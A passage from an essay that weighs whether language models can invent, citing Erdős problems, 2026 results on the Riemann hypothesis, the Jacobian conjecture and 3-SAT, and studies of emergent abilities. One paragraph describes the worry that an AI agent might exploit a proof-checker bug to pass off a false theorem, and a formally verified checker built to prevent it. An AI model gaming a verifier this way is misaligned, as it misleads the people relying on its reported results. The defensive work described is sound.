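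The searches were still difficult. The relevant paper for Problem 515 doesn't mention Erdős or his question, and it proves something more general in different vocabulary. The solution to Problem 1043 appears in a side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. For Problem 750, GPT-5 found a paper with a partial result and added a missing step. The paper shows that nearly all the points in any part of a certain network split into two groups with no links inside either group. GPT-5 went beyond retrieval by making the easy deduction that the larger group must contain nearly half the points, which is what Erdős had asked for.

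In a more awkward case from the same collection, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant and correct proof of one half of the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the full answer nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof as GPT-5's. They suspect that GPT-5 remembered Alon's proof without its source, but it may have worked the proof out itself. Its wrong arguments look like attempts to work the proof out, but someone who half remembered a proof might make them too. In either case, the result was not historically new.

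### Other hard cases

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers can never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

No one had found this result before, and anyone can check it. But the computer only tested candidates using a method that Lander and Parkin had given it, so the invention was theirs. If a language model chose which numbers to try and wrote the search program, more of the credit would go to the model.

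A known technique can also have a new use. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes a case in which researchers were stuck on a geometry problem and Google's Gemini brought in the Kirszbraun extension theorem from a distant part of mathematics. The paper calls this "retrieving" a theorem, which is accurate for the theorem itself, but Gemini also had to connect it to the problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 with tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to it. A definition of invention that excludes moving ideas between fields would also exclude much celebrated mathematics.

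The most demanding kind of invention is a concept that reorganises a field. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. It gives AI examples of the first two, including formulas that language models found for particle collisions, but has a question mark in the space for AI-made frameworks.

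The table below shows which of these cases count as invention under each definition. The third column of answers uses the definition proposed above, which excludes lookup and any search that someone else narrowed.

| Case | New to the maker | New to history | Invention | Transformational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a forgotten published proof | No | No | No | No |
| Working out a published proof again | Yes | No | No | No |
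| Counterexample from a search that people designed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Known technique carried into a new field | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Concept that reorganises a field | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary human research would not pass the strictest test. Boden writes that the vast majority of historically new work by professional scientists and artists is exploratory, and that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring. Shalyt and colleagues put general relativity in their highest category, but they place Karl Schwarzschild's solution of its equations, which led to black holes, closer to the lowest. If invention means transformation, someone could say that language models have not yet invented anything, but most scientists never do either. That claim is also much narrower than LeCun's statement in March 2025 that the models could not invent solutions to new problems.

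### Whether a system trained on human text can only recombine it

People often support premise 1 with an argument that doesn't rely on test results. They argue that everything a language model produces depends on its training text, so it can only recombine what people have written and therefore can't produce anything new.

A model's answers do depend on its training text, at least if "depends" is loose enough to allow for what post-training adds. A model trained on different text would have different weights and give different answers. But a mathematician with a different education would also give different answers, as Turing pointed out.

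Recombining known techniques can produce something new. Suppose a field has 1,000 known techniques and a problem needs three of them together. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three. If researchers published 100,000 papers a year and each tried a different combination, trying them all would take more than 1,600 years. Most of the combinations have therefore never been written down. Nearly all of them are also useless, so the skill lies in choosing the useful ones. The point is even stronger in formal mathematics, where every proof in a system such as Lean is a sequence of permitted steps from a fixed list, yet people still find new proofs.

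A better version of the argument is about abilities. Nolfi (2023) suggested in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* that a model trained to predict human text can acquire only the abilities of the people who wrote it. People shaped language with their own abilities, so those should be enough to understand it, and training to predict text creates no pressure to develop others. This is plausible, but human abilities have been enough for every invention so far, so a system limited to them could still invent. Nolfi accepts that such models might perform better than people. He also contrasts them with systems such as AlphaZero, which learn by trial and error and have no such limit. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has since added some trial and error to language model training, so the limit he suggested may not fully apply.

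Others think the largest discoveries are beyond language models. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) discusses whether some of these require changing the space of possible explanations, using the example of Max Planck's 1900 proposal that matter exchanges energy in discrete amounts. It also summarises Zahavy's argument that Einstein arrived at the equivalence principle (the idea that someone falling freely does not feel gravity) by imagining the experience of falling, and that a system that only compresses data could not do the same.

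If this is right, it rules out some transformational inventions but none of the other kinds in the table. It may be wrong even about those. Ludwig Boltzmann had already divided energy into small equal portions in 1877 to make a calculation easier, and Planck borrowed the method. Einstein built general relativity with a geometry that mathematicians had developed decades earlier. Both men did something with these parts that nobody else had done, but their work looks more like combination than the word "jump" suggests. The way Einstein got the idea of falling is also only weak evidence that there is no other way to get it.

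### Showing that an answer was not in the training text

Applying the definition requires checking whether a result is historically new, usually by searching the literature. After the October episode, mathematicians began reporting on Bloom's site when GPT-5 and other models searched for a solution to a problem and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call such a failed search a "soft certificate" that the problem is open.

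It can be hard to tell whether a language model's solution is new. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, posted a solution to Erdős problem 333, which he and Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

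The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts from a wiki that tracks AI work on these problems, with data to the end of June 2026. For about 30% of the results in which people played no significant part and nobody knew of comparable literature beforehand, someone found comparable literature afterwards. More may turn up for the rest.

This suggests giving more weight to famous problems. If hardly anyone has thought about a question, a solution can go unnoticed for decades. Specialists had discussed the unit distance conjecture since 1946 and generally believed it was true, so a published counterexample would have been very hard to miss.

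A developer could also search the training data. This would catch a copied proof, but it could easily miss the same idea written in German or in the vocabulary of another field, as with Problems 1043 and 515. Testing a model on new problems that nobody has posted online avoids direct copying, but a problem can be new to its author and still closely resemble an old one.

Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date and see whether it can make a later discovery. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

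By April 2026 they had tried something more modest. They showed models of this kind a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than ones with the same design trained on web text, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best one, the model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a real but very small step beyond the training text, which contained no computer code.

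Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany got into the 13-billion-parameter model, probably through documents with wrong dates or modern introductions. Levine and colleagues also used present-day Claude models in post-training, after which an earlier version was "speaking in listicles".

Researchers check for such leaks by measuring a model's "surprise" at descriptions of dated events, meaning how improbable it rates the text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a test with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, in which surprise began to rise around the date when each model's training text ended. But a rise alone doesn't rule out a leak. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, reports that surprise rose for later years in models of older text whether or not their training text stopped in 1840. One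 of those models had trained on a collection that included the test text itself. The 1913 study also tested its models with direct questions about events. A correct answer about a later event can reveal a leak, but a wrong answer proves little, since a model may fail to recall a fact that was in its training text.

The most ambitious proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes it as giving an AI system all knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. But Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so the system would already have the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model couldn't reach. To test that claim, researchers would have to use only text from before 1907.

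The wording of the question also matters, because a researcher who asks whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time has already revealed most of the answer. BACON's programmers did much the same when they told it to look for equations. If the question were neutral and there were no leaks, a success would be very strong evidence of invention. A failure would be weaker evidence against it, because the model could have been too weak to understand the physics of 1910. There is far less text from before 1911 than current models train on, and much of it survives only as poor scans.

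## Open problems solved by language models and what people contributed

At the start of 2026, language models had not solved any famous open problems, which are the clearest test of premise 1. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that they had helped with "minor longstanding problems". As late as April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described results that an expert might have reached after a few months of work.

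By September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had declared that models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) signed and posted, is mostly a complaint that using such problems as benchmarks harms the subject.

### Erdős's unit distance conjecture

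Given *n* points on a sheet of paper, how many pairs can be exactly one centimetre apart? A row of points at that spacing gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours and each pair includes two points.

In 1946 Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Suppose neighbouring points are 1/√65 of a centimetre apart. Then a point is one centimetre from the point 8 steps across and 1 step up, because 8² + 1² = 65, and also from the point 7 across and 4 up, because 7² + 4² = 65. Counting every direction, a point well inside the grid has 16 partners, so a large grid has nearly 8*n* pairs. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, which helps further, but the gain is slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat

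*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

for some constant *C*. As *n* grows, the exponent creeps down towards 1.

The arrangements that OpenAI's model found in May 2026 have more pairs than that. The model found them using known techniques from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers. It also tried to disprove a statement that most specialists were trying to prove. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who said in OpenAI's announcement that the proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through.

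A smaller result from about the same time is better evidence of how little a person needs to contribute. Liam Price, the amateur from the problem 333 case, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of Erdős problem 1196. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years, starting from Erdős's own probabilistic approach. The model used a different approach and produced a correct proof less than a page long.

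### The Jacobian conjecture

A rule that turns one list of numbers into another can be reversed if someone who knows the output can always work out the input. With a single number, this is possible if the rule's graph has the same non-zero slope everywhere, because the graph is then a straight line. With several numbers, the equivalent of the slope is the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks space around each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that a rule using only addition, subtraction and multiplication can always be reversed if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

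On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a rule that Claude Fable 5 had found. It takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and returns these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the input can't be recovered from the output. A reader can check this by hand. The conjecture is therefore false for three or more variables, though the example leaves the two-variable case open.

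Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem. Several mathematicians verified the answer, and by the next morning someone had also checked it in Lean, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University was less impressed, saying in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) that the example mostly shows there are "a lot of polynomials". That seems fair as a comment on how much mathematicians learned from it, but it also supports the claim that the model invented something. The rule has no term of degree above 7, and its coefficients are whole numbers between −12 and 12. About 10^503 rules fit those limits. Many of them may be counterexamples, but people had looked for one since 1939 without success, so something must have narrowed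 the search a great deal. It is less clear how much of the narrowing happened in Claude's reasoning and how much in programs it ran.

### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each involving three yes-or-no choices. The task is to find choices that satisfy every condition. With *n* choices there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 10^30 for *n* = 100. Over several decades, people found algorithms that lowered the base of the power little by little, until they needed about 1.31ⁿ steps, or some 500 billion for *n* = 100.

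In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no algorithm can get the base below some fixed number greater than 1. Researchers used it to show that many other problems are hard, so those results are no longer supported.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked Lean proof, on 26 October 2026, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. For any base above 1, even 1.001, the new kind of algorithm takes fewer steps than that base raised to the power *n*, once *n* is large enough. It may still be far too slow to be practical, and whether P equals NP, a question about much faster algorithms, remains open.

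Anthropic also posted a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). It reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. This directly contradicts premise 1. Someone presumably asked the question, and people may have helped with the rest of the work, but the premise is about solving new problems, and the model found the algorithm that solves this one.

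### The cost of multiplying matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, including whenever they run a language model. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two square matrices with *n* rows. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be split into four smaller ones, and those can be split again, so using his method at every level lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

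People had since lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, which outside researchers have re-proved. On 24 November the company released a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. When two very large tables double in size, the work of multiplying them grows by a factor of 8 with the school method, 7 with Strassen's, about 5.2 with the best human method and about 4.8 with OpenAI's. With an exponent of 2, the factor would have been 4.

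The November half of the result is more surprising, because showing that no faster method exists requires ruling out every possible algorithm, while a model can show that a faster one exists by producing it.

The result also contradicted what many experts believed, as did the refutations of the unit distance conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A system that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have got all three wrong.

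### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula gives a good estimate of how many lie below a given number *x*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain solutions of an equation, the zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. If they do, the formula is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, and the error would be around 10^12, so the formula would get about the first ten digits right.

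In August an Anthropic employee asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it, but it raised the share of zeros that mathematicians could prove lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier.

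On 6 October OpenAI released a 199-page proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It limits the error to roughly *x*^(7/8), which is 10^21 for *x* = 10^24. This is a much looser bound than the roughly 10^12 that the full hypothesis would give, but nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. Experts have since worked through this proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

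Alpöge released the proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. It builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting a repeated root as many times as it repeats. Constructing one with a tenfold root at every point of interest therefore shows that there are at most ten such points. This argument is hard to transfer to whole numbers because repeated roots involve derivatives, which whole numbers don't have.

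The new proof imitates repeated roots with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain acts like one more repetition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Alpöge's account of how this came about. Alpöge thought of combining two arguments from a toy version of the problem, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude suggested using a chain of √*X* lifts for the primes up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote. He has also said that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof ended up needing.

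This was joint work, and one of the two authors was a specialist who had hoped to attack this problem from his student days. It also drew on other AI work, since Alpöge's timeline starts with a determinant that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

There was no paper to read. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Alpöge published only Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the four things they confirmed within a day:

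- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

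In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker processed the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

Earlier in the year, people had worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of proving a theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has never seen an agent try this unless asked to, but AI models had been finding real bugs in the checkers. He had therefore just written a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. This checker accepted Alpöge's proof too.

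### The division of labour

| Result | Who chose the problem | Where the ideas came from | Who or what checked it | Earlier human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | OpenAI | The model, using known number theory | Mathematicians | Erdős's grids |
| Jacobian | Mathew and Alpöge | Claude | Mathematicians and Lean | Keller's formulation |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI and Anthropic | The two companies' models | Lean, and researchers who simplified the proof | Impagliazzo and Paturi's formulation |
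| Matrix multiplication | OpenAI | The model | Lean, and researchers who re-proved the faster method | Methods from Strassen onwards |
| Riemann | Alpöge | Alpöge at first, largely Claude later | Lean and several independent checkers | Stepanov's method |

People posed all five questions, most of them decades before anyone trained a language model. Posing a question well takes work. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom had to decide what some of Erdős's vaguer problems meant before anyone could solve them. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that the questions machines come up with are "either boring or obviously true or obviously false".

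Once someone has posed a question, people may have very little left to do. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes the usual method in October as giving the model a link to an open problem, adding a few words of encouragement, and waiting an hour or two. OpenAI's ten results from August cost about $2,000 in tokens altogether. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that people used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and that the model then formalised them.

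Other results involved closer guidance. On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. In some number systems a number can break into primes in more than one way. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group measures how far a number system is from having only one factorization for each number, and Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted in the 1980s how often each class group should occur. A team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

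Pagano's guidance makes this case weaker evidence of what models can do alone. But it doesn't show that the models needed him, because nobody has published a comparison run without him. A few clear cases in which people stood back are enough to refute the universal claim that models cannot solve new problems. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm and Price's Erdős problem are such cases.

Another difficulty is that a proof can rely on human work without properly crediting it. In October OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

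OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had already caused an argument of this kind. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made. Computational Complexity (2026) traces their approach to a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians had been sharing rumours about where OpenAI's proof came from, and that the company denied all the allegations.

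Failing to credit people's work properly can make a model seem more inventive than it was. The reviewers' complaint about the Yang–Mills proof probably shifts some of the credit from the model to people. But the model did more than retrieve an existing proof, since nobody had the full result before.

The successes also come from a much larger number of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed OpenAI's release of 6 October, which contained papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the company had given its model. OpenAI described about 234 of the 372 (63%) as fully solved, which is 6% of the problems the model tried. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. It published its prompts for only ten results, so for most results outsiders can't tell how much the wording of the prompt helped.

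A model that fails on more than nine in ten open problems is unreliable only by a standard that would make every mathematician unreliable too. People also could not have secretly supplied most of the ideas. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

### Counterexamples, borrowed techniques and new theory

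In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author had offered a more careful version of the sceptical view in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that some of the results so far were counterexamples, like the Jacobian one, while others applied a known technique where experts had not thought to use it, like the unit distance result. They suggested that a specialist in algebraic number theory who set out to disprove the unit distance conjecture would probably have succeeded, but that no such specialist had a reason to try. They also said that no AI had yet developed "a substantial new conceptual framework".

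The part about counterexamples has not held up. On 2 December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked what had happened to the top 100. In the previous six months, 32 had been resolved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples also made up about a fifth of OpenAI's October release, 78 out of 372.

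The gap between a fifth and a quarter is too small to mean much, and mentions measure a problem's fame rather than its depth. Some of the 32 were the work of people with heavy AI assistance. Still, the count is evidence against the suspicion that models succeed mainly by stumbling on exceptions.

Several of the autumn's results are general statements that no single example could establish. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For large tables there are fast ways to compute the determinant. Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that for the permanent there are none, at least if one uses only addition and multiplication. Anthropic's proof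 shows that the number of operations has to grow at least as fast as

exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *c* > 0, which eventually overtakes *n*², *n*¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 where Anthropic's has 4/3, so it is a little weaker. Both are still well short of exponential growth, which is what the best known method needs.

Schneier's point about borrowed techniques holds up better. Leech and colleagues note that the quasi-Riemann paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and the proof of the full hypothesis derives from Stepanov's. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a construction from his own papers in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Yet in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he called the solutions "deeply creative" and remarked that mathematicians, too, have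 only a few tricks that they use repeatedly. Schneier and his co-author also accept that noticing an unexpected connection is a form of creativity. Their objection is therefore compatible with the view that models invent, and the limit they identify is in building theory.

The autumn's proofs contain what look like first steps towards building theory. In May François Charton, an engineer who works on AI for mathematics, had told Physics World that theory building was "completely out of reach right now". OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. She also thought the paper was horribly written. The quasi-Riemann paper introduces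 a new sieve, a tool for sifting out numbers of a particular kind.

The same release contains a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a suitable formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's 62-page proof does not need one, and it relies on two other new theorems from the release. Proving several results that support one another is closer to developing a theory than finding a lucky example is.

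Still, models made these tools while working towards an answer somebody had asked for. People also make tools this way, as Andrew Wiles did to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A theory in the stronger sense gives other mathematicians new objects to study and new questions to ask, and its value becomes clear when they take it up, which usually takes years. No AI-made theory has had time to pass this test. At present, it is reasonable to say that models have produced new constructions and methods, but not a framework comparable to calculus or general relativity.

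### Results that a machine can check

The successes are concentrated where a computer can check whether an answer is right, which fits LeCun's remark about running and checking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, says in Mowshowitz's article that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

Software security fits this pattern outside mathematics. A tester can run the program and see whether the attack works. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that most of the extra flaws disclosed that year in two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, showed signs of AI involvement. In Firefox and Microsoft's products, though, flaws credited to AI made up only a small share of the increase.

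A reliable check does not seem to be enough on its own. Lean can check a proof in any branch of mathematics, but in May Bloom told Physics World that as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field. The difference may be that Erdős left hundreds of short, definite questions, whereas much of the work in category theory is finding the right definitions, and no checker can test whether a definition is fruitful.

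Language models have so far produced nothing in laboratory science comparable to their mathematical results of 2026. They have found new formulas in theoretical physics, but a computer can check the algebra there, as it can in mathematics. Testing an idea in a laboratory requires an experiment. If each experiment takes a week and only one idea in a thousand is right, testing a thousand ideas one after another would take 19 years, whereas a proof checker could reject 999 short wrong proofs in an afternoon. Running experiments in parallel would help, but it would not make cells or chemicals react faster, and it is often unclear whether an experiment failed because the idea was wrong or because the apparatus was faulty.

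## New skills or old abilities drawn out

Language models solved open problems in 2026, but this doesn't show where the ability came from. Premise 2 of the inability argument is that models cannot acquire skills without extensive human help. Some researchers go further and argue that prompting and post-training give a model hardly any new skills and mostly draw out abilities it already had from pretraining.

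It is usually clear whether a person has learned a new skill or is using an old one. A pupil who grew up speaking French, and starts speaking it when the teacher does, has learned nothing from the lesson. This is harder to tell with a language model, because the model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. It could therefore write any proof even before training, but only in the sense that a program picking letters at random could.

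A more useful test is whether the model would have shown the skill without extra training, given a different prompt or a realistic number of attempts. If so, the prompt or the training only drew it out. If not, and the trained model also succeeds on tasks it never practised, it has gained a new skill. Some cases will stay borderline because people can disagree about how many attempts are realistic.

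### Abilities that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Three-digit addition is a typical case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, gives the accuracy of three models that nobody had set out to teach arithmetic: 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

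One of the examples is a warning about premise 3. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing without the changes they had proposed. So even GPT-3's developers may have mistaken a skill the model did not yet have for one that scaling could not produce.

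Critics replied that the sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *q*, and the answer counts only if all five are right, the score is *q*⁵. As *q* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump on a graph. Schaeffer and colleagues found that much of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic disappeared when they gave partial credit.

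Berti and colleagues don't think the choice of measure explains every jump. A model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 has only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000, so they consider partial credit for digits an odd measure of arithmetic. They also describe experiments in which jumps remained under smoother measures. In a 2026 experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, identical except for their random starting points. Near the critical size, the models split into a group that had learned the task and a group that hadn't, and the share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. A graph with one model per size could therefore show a sharp jump or a gentle slope, depending on luck.

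The dispute matters a great deal for forecasting dangerous abilities, but less for deciding whether a model has learned a skill. A model that gets 80% of additions right can add, and one that gets 1% right can't, whatever the shape of the curve between them.

### The Bath and Darmstadt study

Another objection is that the larger models had only become better at in-context learning and had not gained the individual skills. Many of the tests that showed emergence put worked examples in the prompt, and others used instruction-tuned models. Either could raise a model's score for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested.

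Sheng Lu and four colleagues, including Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, tried to separate these influences. They first posted their study in September 2023 and published it in August 2024. They tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, with and without examples in the prompt, and with and without instruction tuning. The cleanest condition was a base model with no examples, because it had neither kind of help.

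In that condition the apparent emergence nearly vanished. The models did only slightly better than guessing, except on a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test of grammar with made-up words, which depends on command of language. Instruction-tuned models could solve many tasks without examples, but these were largely the same tasks base models could solve with examples. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning lets a model do a kind of in-context learning from the instruction alone.

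They therefore attributed the models' abilities to in-context learning, memory and linguistic proficiency. The University of Bath gives the example of questions about social situations. Earlier researchers thought models could answer these because the models "knew" about social situations, but the new study attributed the answers to in-context learning.

The experiment separates the influences well, but its cleanest condition is hard to interpret because a base model may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. It would then score badly even if it had the ability being tested.

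The explanation also makes it harder to claim that models cannot acquire new skills, because it implies that they have skills nobody specifically trained them for. If a few examples in the prompt teach a model a task, it has acquired a skill without an engineer's involvement, though only until the conversation ends. If the examples only draw out a skill it already had, that skill came from pretraining, and larger models have skills that smaller ones lack, since the same examples don't help the smaller ones.

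The study better supports a claim about control, namely that a model needs a user to specify the task. TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024), a notice about the study, is more cautious than the Bath press release. It reports no evidence that models were developing general intelligent behaviour, and its headline says complex thinking is "not (yet)" possible.

That "yet" was wise, given the age of the models. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the newest models in the study from 2023. OpenAI released o1 a month after the study was published, so none of the models it tested had learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Berti and colleagues also question how far the findings apply to later models, citing o3's now-dated score of 87.7% on PhD-level science questions. The study is still good evidence about base models and instruction tuning in 2023, but not about the effects of other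 kinds of training.

Three of the researchers, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), extended the work to instruction tuning in general in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They trained 90 instruction-tuned models from LLaMA-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). The tuned models' scores on a task correlated significantly with those of the base models given examples. The researchers took this to suggest that pretraining data limits what a tuned model can solve.

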